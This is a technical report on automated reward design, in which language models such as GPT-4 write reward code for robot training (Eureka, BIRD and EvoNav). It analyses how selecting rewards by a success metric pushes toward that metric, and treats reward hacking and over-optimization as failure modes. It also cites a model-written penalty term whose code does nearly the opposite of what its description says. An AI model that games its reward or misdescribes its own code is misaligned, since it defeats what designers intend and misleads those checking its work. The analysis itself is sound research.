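# How selecting generated reward code by its training results turns the success metric into a target

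## How a search over reward code works

In automated reward design, a search program, rather than an engineer, writes the scoring rule from which a reinforcement-learning system learns. Since 2023 the program has usually been built around a large language model. The model writes a batch of candidate rules as short pieces of code, and a learning algorithm trains a simulated robot on each. The program then keeps the rule whose robot performed best and prompts the model to improve on it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to 29 simulated robotics tasks and reports that its rules beat the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks.

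In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a *policy*, a function that takes in the state of an environment (such as the joint angles and speeds of a humanoid) and outputs an action (such as the torques on its joints). The policy is now nearly always a neural network. After every action, a *reward function* returns a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to make the sum of these numbers as high as possible. These numbers are the algorithm's only information about the task. Training involves randomness in the network's initial weights, the starting positions and the exploratory actions, and a single number, the *seed*, fixes all of it for a given run. The same reward function can produce a better or worse policy with a different seed.

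Writing the reward is the hard part. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why a humanoid learns to run poorly when its reward is just distance travelled. It may take prohibitively long to find anything that increases the distance, and it may cover ground in ways nobody wanted, such as rolling or running with flailing arms. So practitioners add a term for energy spent or for an upright torso, adjust the weights, retrain, check the result and repeat. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

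An automated search takes over this routine, and it consists of two loops, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning: it takes one candidate reward, R, and trains a policy to maximize it. The *outer loop* proposes the candidates, compares the policies they produce, and keeps or revises the best. For the comparison it needs a yardstick common to all candidates, since otherwise a reward could win simply by handing out large numbers. That yardstick is the *fitness metric*, F. Where R scores single moments, F scores a whole trained policy: how far the humanoid ran, or in what share of attempts a pair of hands got the cap off a bottle. (F may itself miss part of what the designer had in mind, which is a separate problem.)

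### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a small experiment framed in evolutionary terms to explain why one might not train directly on F, even if F measures success. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, the agent learns by Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried all 3,240 rewards on a grid of values for the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each reward, they averaged the fitness of agents across randomly drawn layouts.

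Many of these rewards beat the best reward based only on fitness-raising events. The winner gave 1.0 or 0.5 for the two states without hunger, and subtracted 0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and only 0.01 when it was just hungry. It therefore rewarded drinking, which F never does. The size of the thirst penalty mattered a good deal. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made avoiding thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough. In one condition of a second experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of some 54,000 rewards encouraged opening boxes from the start, when they held no food, and agents that had practised on empty boxes could exploit the food as soon as it arrived.

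Q-learning eventually converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so much of this advantage presumably comes from speed, because the better reward lets the agent learn the useful habit within its lifetime. Singh and colleagues describe two kinds of adaptation. The agent adapts to its own environment, and the reward adapts to a population of environments and to the agent's structure. In a search over reward code, the inner loop corresponds to the first kind and the outer loop to the second.

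The designer's problem is then to choose a reward by the policy it leads to, whatever the reward itself looks like. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper of October 2026, writes this *reward design problem* as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces in environment $M$ when it trains on $R$. F turns that policy into a number, the expectation averages over the chance in the process, and the outer maximization picks a reward from the permitted set $\mathcal{R}$, which for Eureka is any executable reward program over the environment's variables. The inner loop sits inside $\mathcal{A}_M$ and has a maximization of its own:

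$$\mathcal{A}_M(R) \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count more than late ones. F does not appear in the second line.

Two practical difficulties follow from the first formula. The outer loop can only query F by training a policy and measuring it, and it gets no gradient to show which line of reward code to change. The expectation also has to be estimated from however many training runs the budget allows. Singh and colleagues averaged over many simulated lifetimes for each reward, while Eureka uses one training run.

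### Eureka, step by step

The program starts with a task description, the environment's source code, and the fitness metric F. The task description can be as short as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". A script cuts the source code down to the part that computes the robot's observations, which gives the language model the names of the available variables. The prompt leaves out the benchmark's hand-written reward, called the *reference reward*. The rest of the prompt contains generic advice on format and scaling, and a request that the code return the total reward and each of its components by name.

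1. The language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another. Some of them crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains one policy on each working candidate. The settings are those of the benchmark, which its makers had tuned to suit the reference rewards.
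3. F scores each policy. For the running humanoid F is the progress made per step; for the cabinet task it is 1 if the door has opened past a fixed point and 0 otherwise; for a hand that turns an object it is the number of target orientations reached in a row.
4. The program takes the candidate with the highest score, the argmax. If that score also beats everything from earlier rounds, the candidate becomes the new overall best.
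5. A script writes up how the winner's training went, in a text that Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*. It lists the value of every reward component, and of F, at intervals during training.
6. The language model receives the winning code, this text and some advice on reading it, and the next round begins with 16 new versions.

The advice in the last step is to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero. If a component hardly changes during training, the learner cannot optimize it as written, so it should be rescaled, rewritten or dropped. In one example from the paper, the model revised a reward for turning an object by changing a scaling constant in the rotation term, giving the distance term a new functional form, and adding a penalty on angular velocity.

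Only the latest winner and its reflection stay in the prompt, and each round builds on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The program stores the overall best separately and returns it at the end.

Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per environment. Each run had five rounds of 16 candidates, which makes 80 candidates per run and 400 per environment, and took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Each candidate that executed got one PPO training. Apart from one ablation, the published results use the best of the five runs rather than their average, which adds another layer of selection. Only the final reward got more than one training. Ma and colleagues trained with it five times using PPO, scored each training by its best value of F among ten checkpoints, and averaged the five scores.

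Ma and colleagues tested two of the ingredients by removing them. When the feedback contained only the values of F, without the component statistics, the average score on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, normalized against the human-written rewards, fell by 28.6%. When they generated 32 first attempts in a single round instead of splitting the same number of candidates over two rounds, the result was worse, which suggests that revision helps in a way that more sampling alone does not.

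### Earlier searches

Researchers were searching for reward functions before language models could write them. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively because they were studying what makes a reward good, not how to find one efficiently. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps the fitter ones. On the same hungry-and-thirsty grid, the evolved rewards did better than the best one from exhaustive search, and adding irrelevant variables slowed the evolution only a little. Niekum, Barto and Spector developed the approach further in a journal paper that year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*.

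AutoRL, from Google, searched a narrower space at a larger scale. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a fixed list of reward terms, such as distance to the goal, collisions, turning and clearance from obstacles. They used an optimizer to search over the terms' weights and kept the trial whose policy reached the goal most often. Faust and colleagues then applied the method to four standard simulated movement tasks, training up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time. On the humanoid task, with distance as the objective and one of their two learning algorithms, tuning the reward beat tuning the algorithm's settings by 489%.

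Ma and colleagues describe all of this earlier work as searching only over parameters within given templates. That is true of AutoRL, but genetic programming already searched over free-form programs. The language model improved the proposals. Random mutation of code mostly produces useless programs, whereas a language model can use the environment's variables and the way people usually write rewards to generate plausible first attempts. Singh and colleagues evaluated 3,240 rewards to set the four entries of a table, while Eureka searches over arbitrary Python with 400. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests why it became practical to train a whole policy for every candidate.

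### The common loop and its variants

By 2026 Eureka had many successors, which were hard to compare because each used its own language model, learning algorithm and test environments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program. The shared loop has five stages: generate candidate rewards, verify them, train policies, evaluate the policies, and select. Eureka fits this loop almost unchanged. The main addition is verification, which screens candidates before any policy is trained on them. CARD, for instance, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and rejects a new reward if it fails to rank the successful ones above the failures.

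The paper describes one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded, though the same model had written both rewards from the same prompt. Eureka kept the best reward and sent it back for revision.

BIRD's standard search generates eight candidates in each of five rounds, half as many per round as Eureka originally used, and so trains 40 policies. Each policy trains for a million environment steps, or 20 million on Assistax, a set of assistive-care tasks that runs on a faster simulator. CARD is the exception, as it writes one reward per round and trains only four policies in total. How a search divides its budget between candidates per round and number of rounds seems to matter less than Eureka's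 own comparison suggests. With 16 candidates in total, results were about the same on seven of ten tasks from Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm exercises, whether the search generated the candidates in a single round, one at a time, or somewhere in between. The single round did worst on three of the harder tasks, so feedback appears to help when first attempts leave room for improvement.

The most important difference between the methods is where the ranking comes from. A *supervised* search, such as Eureka, has access to the benchmark's own score while it runs. An *unsupervised* search never has access to that score and relies on another judge. RDA, one such method, gives frames from a video of the policy to a vision-language model, which rates how far the robot completed the task; other methods use people as judges. BIRD's experiments fit the first definition only partly. On Meta-World,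 the supervised methods ranked candidates by the same success flag that supplied the final score. On the other three suites, they ranked candidates by the return of the reference reward, while the final score was a separate quantity such as distance covered. The language model was never given the reference reward's code, but that reward still served as F.

Methods also differ in how they use the ranking. Eureka and RDA select greedily, carrying the top candidate forward and dropping the rest. Population methods develop several lines of rewards at once. REvolve keeps rewards in separate "islands", creates new ones from parents sampled by fitness, and adds a new reward to an island only if it scores at least the island's average. RF-Agent arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branch to extend. LIMEN keeps an archive of the best candidate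 in each of many categories, defined by program complexity and how much the policy observes. CARD keeps revising a single reward and doesn't rank candidates.

It is unclear whether the more elaborate schemes justify their added complexity. Among the six published methods that BIRD compared, REvolve performed best, falling behind only on the humanoid suite, but no other method consistently beat the rest. BIRD also switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Four of them clearly helped, and none of the four was part of the selection stage.

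## Why choosing among rewards optimizes the metric

Eureka's learning algorithm never receives F, and F appears nowhere in the reward code, yet the search as a whole pushes F upwards. The argument for this needs only a few premises:

1. Candidate rewards differ in the F that their policies reach.
2. The outer loop keeps the candidate with the highest F.
3. The survivor seeds the next round, so the new candidates resemble it.
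4. Apart from having to run, nothing else about a candidate affects whether it survives.

Features that raise F therefore accumulate over the rounds, whether or not anyone intended them. These can be features of the code, such as a scaling constant, or of the behaviour, such as a crouching gait. Inheritance is the premise most likely to fail. If the language model generated each round's code without drawing on the code in its prompt, the loop would still select among rewards, but their features would not accumulate.

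A little algebra makes this exact for a single round. Take n independent candidates with no ties, and let u be the fraction of all the rewards the model might write that a given candidate outscores. It wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies its share among winners by $n u^{n-1}$. For any feature φ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{winner}}[\varphi] = \mathbb{E}[\varphi] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(n u^{n-1}, \varphi\big)$$

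The weight $n u^{n-1}$ depends only on a candidate's rank under F. If the top-scoring tenth of candidates, and no others, share a feature, 81% of the winners will have it when n is 16.

A revision that Ma and colleagues print in full illustrates the "whether or not anyone intended them" part. A simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward contained only a term for closeness to the target, and its policy scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, to keep the spinning stable, and the score rose to 10.43. But the code subtracts $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$ whenever the angular speed ω exceeds 5. That is nearly 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, and practically nothing at 6. The term penalizes a narrow band of speeds and leaves fast spinning alone, more or less the opposite of its description. The program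 kept it because the number went up. (Each score comes from a single training run, so the new term may not even have caused the rise.)

### The filter and the feedback

The success metric F influences the search in two ways. It acts as a filter, since the argmax over F decides which reward survives, and as feedback, since the language model receives the values of F before it writes the next batch. The filter works even if the proposals are generated without any information about F, as in Niekum's genetic programming, where they were random mutations. Feedback can also work without a filter, as in CARD, which shows the model the score of its one current reward and never ranks candidates.

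Eureka uses both, but its prompt doesn't include the formula for F. The environment code in the prompt covers only the observations, and the values of F appear as a list under a label that can be misleading. For the hand, the label is "success_rate", though the values climb above 9 because F counts consecutive successes. For the humanoid, the label is "consecutive_successes", though F measures forward progress. The model hardly needs the formula for the humanoid, since the stated goal is speed and the observation code already computes how near the robot is to a target now and one step ago. Other metrics are harder to guess. For example, the model couldn't learn from the description of the cabinet task that a door counts as open at 0.39.

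The filter can even override the task description. Ma and colleagues used the benchmark's official task texts where they could, and the text for DoorOpenInward describes the task as closing an open door. But F registers a success when "door_handle_dist" exceeds 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. A reward that followed the text would score zero, and the filter would discard it. Here the override would be welcome, since the text looks like a mistake, but the filter would also override a correct description if F were wrong.

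There is little evidence on which channel matters more. Ma and colleagues removed the component statistics from the feedback but left the values of F in, so their experiment doesn't separate the two channels. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closer to separating them. Neither putting the value of F into the feedback nor presenting the metric under an alias had a clear effect across nine tasks. Ranking candidates by task success was one of four design choices, out of 30, that clearly helped.

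The same paper's comparison of width against depth helps show what the filter does on its own, because a search that spends its whole budget in one round gives the model no feedback. With 16 candidates, the single round fell behind on only three of the ten Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, picking and placing). This is limited evidence for the filter, because the published methods were already near the ceiling on six of the other seven tasks, which left little room for any arrangement to do better.

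With 80 candidates, though, a single round did no worse than five rounds of 16. Mean task success over all ten tasks was 0.01 higher with the single round. On pushing, peg insertion and pick-and-place, which still had room for improvement, it was 0.04 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.10. Schedules that started wide and narrowed, or the reverse, also made little difference. Feedback seems to help a small search on a hard task, and a larger search can do about as well by filtering alone. If so, hiding F from the language model would do little to reduce the pressure towards F.

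### How strongly the filter pushes

Suppose a fraction p of the rewards a model might write lead to an exploit, a behaviour that doesn't do what the designer wanted but scores higher on F than any behaviour that does. The chance that n independent draws include at least one such reward is $1 - (1-p)^n$, and one is enough, because the argmax will pick it. The table gives this chance for the search sizes in Eureka's experiments.

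| Candidates | Chance of meeting an exploit, p = 0.02 | Chance of meeting an exploit, p = 0.001 | Divergence (nats) | Equivalent to keeping the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one round) | 28% | 1.6% | 1.84 | 16% |
| 80 (one run) | 80% | 7.7% | 3.39 | 3.4% |
| 400 (five runs) | 99.97% | 33% | 4.99 | 0.7% |

An engineer who tries three or four rewards by hand will probably never see a behaviour that one reward in fifty produces, but a search with 400 candidates will almost certainly include such a reward, and will return it as the best result.

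The last two columns measure the pressure without assuming anything about exploits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats, expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Between the winner of n draws and a single ordinary draw, it follows directly from the weight derived above:

$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

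For comparison, keeping only the top fraction q of a distribution gives a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, which is the basis for the last column. Because of the logarithm, five times as many candidates add only about 1.6 nats. Ties lower the divergence, so *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound. Ties matter when the metric is a success rate, because if half the candidates in a round solve the task perfectly, the argmax picks among them arbitrarily and exerts hardly any selection pressure.

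Eureka's draws are independent only within a round, so these numbers are approximations that could be too high or too low. If a reward containing an exploit scores best in an early round, the next round's candidates are revisions of it. If a quarter of those revisions keep the exploit, a round of 16 will lack it only 1% of the time, compared with 72% at p = 0.02. Comparing the search with a chain of revisions that keeps a random candidate each round gives an upper bound on this effect. Each of the five selections contributes at most 1.84 nats, or 9.2 in total, the same as a single selection from about 26,000 independent draws. The true figure for the last round's winner depends on how much the revisions inherit, and none of these estimates include the effect of the feedback channel.

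Treating p as the same for every task causes an error in the other direction. An average of 2% might mean 20% on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the rest. In that case, the chance of an exploit on a randomly chosen task can't exceed 10%, however many draws are made.

### What happens when selection goes too far

The best-of-n formula became familiar through work on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a model write n answers to a prompt and kept the one that a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human preferences, scored highest. Despite its name, the reward model corresponds to F here and not to R, since it does the choosing. To have a known truth to compare against, they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As n grew, the true score of the selected answers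 rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the curve

$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

fitted well, where α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the imitating model. It peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and beyond that point further selection does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

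A reward search with 400 candidates, at 5 nats, falls within the range Gao and colleagues measured, but their curve shouldn't be used to predict its effect. They warn against using the divergence to compare optimization methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. In reward search, the candidates are also programs, and each goes through a full reinforcement-learning run, so a small shift in the distribution of programs could mean a large shift in behaviour. Gao and colleagues' result shows that selection by an imperfect score can backfire without any gradient, but we can't use it to determine how many candidates it takes for a reward search to backfire.

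Later papers have mostly refined this picture. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) keeps the formula as its measure of the degree of optimization and studies whether combining several reward models reduces the damage. Another line of work softens the argmax by drawing the winner at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta F}$ in the notation used here. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that adjusting this softness along with n allows a better trade between score and divergence than changing n alone. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the divergence by

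$$\ln \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\beta R_{\max}}}$$

where N is the number of draws and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible score. For 16 candidates, a success rate between 0 and 1, and β = 1, this comes to 0.90 nats, about half the pressure of the hard argmax. REvolve, which samples parents by fitness, already does something of this kind when it chooses what to breed from. A softer choice also gives up some of the gain in F, of course, which is presumably why most of the published searches don't bother.

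### Why the pressure is hard to see

Nobody conceals the selection, but it is hard to detect from the reward code or the agent's behavior. An engineer who reads the winning reward finds terms for distance, grip and speed, but no term for F and no record of the 79 rejected candidates. Watching the agent doesn't reveal the selection either, because the agent only maximizes R.

The usual check for *reward hacking*, where a policy collects high reward without doing the task, compares R with F. If R climbs during training while F stays flat, the reward is at fault. This check is useful, and Eureka's loop in effect applies it to every candidate, because a reward that the agent can hack at the expense of F is not selected. But the check depends on F being correct. Ma and colleagues define F as an evaluation by the "ground truth reward function", and CARD uses the benchmark's success flag to decide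 which recordings count as successes when it screens new rewards. When a behaviour raises F without accomplishing what the designer wanted, R and F rise together, and comparing them does not reveal the problem.

The pressure might still become visible over time, if the reward code comes to resemble the benchmark's own reward as the search improves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect the optimal policy. A distance of 0 means that the two lead to the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. The test covered four methods, with ten seeds and five rounds each, on the ten Meta-World tasks and four from the MuJoCo suite.

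The rewards generally did not move towards the reference reward. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by up to 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, Eureka's rewards moved away by 0.06 and RDA's by 0.08, and only CARD's moved closer. Closeness didn't predict success either, as the correlation between distance and the rank of the benchmark score was −0.08 on one suite and +0.08 on the other. The MuJoCo result is more surprising because, in the paper's main comparison, Eureka ranked its MuJoCo candidates by their return on the reference reward, yet this selection didn't make their code more like that reward.

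This fits the argument from selection, since the filter selects a reward by what it leads to, regardless of its form. Ma and colleagues found much the same with a cruder measure, the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones over training. One reward for the cabinet task had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward and a normalized score of 11.98, where 1 would match the human reward. However, the EPIC test compares rewards on states that a competent policy visits, so it can't show how much two rewards disagree in the strange states that an exploit would reach.

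### Objections

A budget of 80 candidates can be enough to matter, even though it is tiny beside the millions of steps in each training run, because the outer loop doesn't have to find the behaviour itself. The inner loop does that, and the outer loop only picks which of 80 well-optimized behaviours to keep. A small budget does make very rare exploits hard to find. If one reward in a thousand leads to an exploit, a single run will probably miss it. Over a suite of 29 tasks with 400 candidates each, however, the same rate would produce an exploit on nine or ten tasks. Budgets also grow as training gets cheaper.

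One objection is that the language model writes sensible rewards, and evidence supports it. In the EPIC test, generated rewards were far closer to the reference than random ones, with distances of 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. During the development of BIRD's own search methods, a check that each reward favours an expert's demonstration over a random policy rejected none of about 600 candidates. The mathematics also supports the objection. The weight $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, so one round of selection can make a behaviour at most n times as likely as among the proposals. If the model produces an exploit once in a million rewards, choosing among 400 independent candidates raises that to no more than 1 in 2,500.

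A good prior can't determine which of the sensible-looking rewards the filter selects, because the prior applies to code and F applies to the trained policy. As with the button-pressing robot arm, a single prompt can yield both a reward that works well and one that fails completely, so the filter has a wide range of F values to select from even among plausible programs. The BIRD paper hypothesizes that, as reward-design methods become stronger, their language models will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

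Ma and colleagues openly define their problem as finding reward code that maximizes F, and they acknowledge that F may not fully match human intent. But this disclosure is in the description of the method, so it is not part of the reward or the policy that other people reuse. They also present Eureka's rewards as "white-box" code that people can read, unlike learned rewards. Reading R helps people find bugs in it but doesn't help them much in finding out what the search selected for, though someone who checks the code line by line could easily believe that it does.

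### Several selections in a row

Training a policy for every candidate is expensive, which gives designers a reason to screen candidates with something cheaper first. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, do this for a robot that has to cross a 12-by-12-metre square among up to 20 walking people. The search works with eight candidate rewards at a time and has three stages:

- For ten generations, no policy is involved. The program takes 100 recorded scenarios with ten trajectories each, ranks the trajectories by fixed rules (success before progress before collision), and scores each reward by how well its own ranking agrees. The language model then mutates and recombines the rewards.
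- For 16 rounds, each reward trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the model revises the reward in the light of the results.
- For three rounds, each reward trains a full policy for ten million steps, again followed by revision.

This comes to 232 evaluations, of which only 24 are full trainings. Zhao and colleagues put the total at 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD. Such quick screening weakens the objection about small budgets, because a search can apply more selection in the same GPU time.

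All three stages push the rewards towards the evaluation metrics. The first applies rules taken directly from the metrics, and the later two measure them. The feedback also includes more information about the metrics than Eureka's does, since the prompt material defines every one, from success rate to path length. The printed algorithm passes all eight candidates from each stage to the next, although Zhao and colleagues describe the early stages as weeding out poor ones. After the first stage, then, most of the pressure towards the metrics seems to come from revising the rewards in response to them, with a ranking at the end.

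The scheme assumes that rewards that do well in a low-compute stage will also do well in a high-compute one. The paper proposes to test this with rank correlations between stages, but instead shows that the distributions of performance look similar. This is weaker evidence, because two distributions can match even when individual rewards rank differently in each. The ablation is more persuasive. With randomized crowd behaviour, the hand-designed baseline CrowdNav++ succeeded in 89.4% of episodes. EvoNav's reward reached 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third, while collisions fell from 7.9% for the baseline to 4.5%.

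Two of the metrics that the paper lists as secondary got worse. The share of time the robot spent in the predicted paths of people around it rose from 4.2 for the baseline to 7.7 (presumably per cent), and its average closest distance to a person fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42. The rewards from Eureka and CARD led to nearly the same increase in intrusion. EvoNav's language model was given the intrusion figure along with the success rate in every round of the last two stages, but the final reward still nearly doubled intrusion while improving success and reducing collisions.

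## When the winner had a lucky training run

Eureka scores each candidate reward from a single training run, so the score also depends on the random seed, which this report has ignored so far. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can therefore pick an average reward that had a good seed over a better reward.

Write the measured score of candidate i as

$$\hat F_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the candidate's expected F over all seeds and $\varepsilon_i$ is the seed noise. The noise averages zero for any candidate picked in advance, but not for the winner, w. The *selection bias*

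$$B = \mathbb{E}[\hat F_w - \mu_w] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_w]$$

is the amount by which the winner's score overstates what its reward would achieve, on average, if somebody trained on it again. The covariance formula for a single round of selection already implies that B is positive, if we let seed noise take the place of the feature φ. A lucky run raises a candidate's rank, so luck is over-represented among winners in the same way as a useful scaling constant. Unlike the constant, it isn't in the code and needn't recur in the next training run.

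### The optimizer's curse

The effect is well known in decision analysis, where Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let b be the candidate that really is best. Then

$$\mu_w - \hat F_w \;\le\; \mu_w - \hat F_b \;\le\; \mu_b - \hat F_b$$

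The left-hand inequality holds because the winner scored at least as high as b, and the right-hand one holds because b has the highest true value. The last expression averages zero, so on average the winner's true value is lower than its score, unless the search is certain to pick the best candidate. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

The shortfall can be large. If three options are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but more slowly than the 2006 article indicated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of noise, the average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22, even though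 the choice is right 73% of the time.

### The size of the bias

To put a number on B for a reward search, suppose that the true values $\mu_i$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the seed noise an independent one with standard deviation σ. The measured scores are then normal with variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and the best of n lies on average $m(n)\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

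$$m(n) = \int_0^1 \Phi^{-1}(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The expected maximum of n standard normal draws, m(n), is an average of normal quantiles, again with weight $n u^{n-1}$. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected range, which is twice m(n), so m(n) is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The paper's approximation formula gives 1.77 for 16 draws.

For any candidate, a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of its measured distance from the mean is, in expectation, noise. The argmax looks only at the measured score, so the same share applies to the winner, and

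$$B = m(n)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{true lead} = m(n)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If the true success rates of 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 0.10, and seed noise has the same standard deviation, the winner will measure about 0.25 above the average candidate. Only half of that lead, 0.125, is real, and the rest is luck. If the program instead trains each candidate with five seeds and ranks the averages, the noise variance falls to a fifth. The part due to luck drops to about 0.03, and the real lead rises to 0.16 because the program picks better rewards. This takes 80 training runs instead of 16.

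The ratio of σ to τ matters more than the number of candidates, and it probably gets worse as a search goes on. First attempts vary so much, as they did for the button-pressing arm, that a little seed noise hardly matters. Later rounds produce revisions of one parent, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that these mostly tune coefficients. If the true spread shrinks to 0.03 while the noise stays at 0.10, the best of 16 looks 0.18 better than average but is only 0.015 better. The language model is then given statistics from that run as evidence of what worked and asked to build on them.

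A lucky score can also keep a better reward from being selected. Eureka doesn't retest its stored overall best during the search, so a reward that scored 0.95 in round one because of a good seed will stay ahead of a better reward that scores 0.90 without such luck in round four.

The normal model is a simplification. A success rate can't exceed 1, which limits the overstatement for rewards that score near the top. But training often either works or fails, and this noise is far from normal and can make the overstatement larger. Suppose that each of 16 rewards produces a perfect policy under 30% of seeds and one that always fails under the rest. If each reward is trained with one seed, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one scores 100%, but the winner's expected score when retrained with a new seed is 30%.

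### Correcting the score by calculation

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to pull every estimate towards the mean before relying on it. In the normal model, this multiplies the winner's apparent lead by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is one half in the example. Companies that run online experiments have the same problem because they launch whichever product change tested best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the experiments selected for launch often have inflated effect estimates and invalid confidence intervals, and they propose a correction of this kind.

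A reward search can't easily do the same, because one training run per candidate reveals only the total variance. The same scores could come from real differences between rewards with little training noise, or from identical rewards with noisy training. Estimating σ requires training at least some candidates more than once. A poor guess leaves part of the bias in place, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out for a prior that is too wide.

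When all candidates are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the reported score but not the ranking, so the same candidate is chosen. When some rewards train less reliably than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. Picking the highest raw score favours the less reliable rewards because they are more likely to get an extreme score, and shrinkage lowers their high scores more.

### More candidates or more seeds

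A designer with a fixed number of training runs must choose between testing new candidates and repeating runs of existing ones. The table shows what the formulas give for 80 runs, with a true spread of 0.10 and two levels of seed noise.

| Candidates × seeds | True lead, noise 0.10 | Overstatement, noise 0.10 | True lead, noise 0.20 | Overstatement, noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 1 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.109 | 0.434 |
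| 40 × 2 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 20 × 4 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 16 × 5 | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 0.105 |
| 8 × 10 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.048 |

At the lower noise level, the quality of the chosen reward hardly changes as the split goes from one seed per candidate to four. This is a fair defence of Eureka's practice of training each candidate once, because someone who cares only about finding a good reward loses very little by it. But the winner's score is badly inflated with one seed and nearly right with four. With noise of 0.20, single runs are a poor choice both for finding a good reward and for scoring it, and four or five seeds do best.

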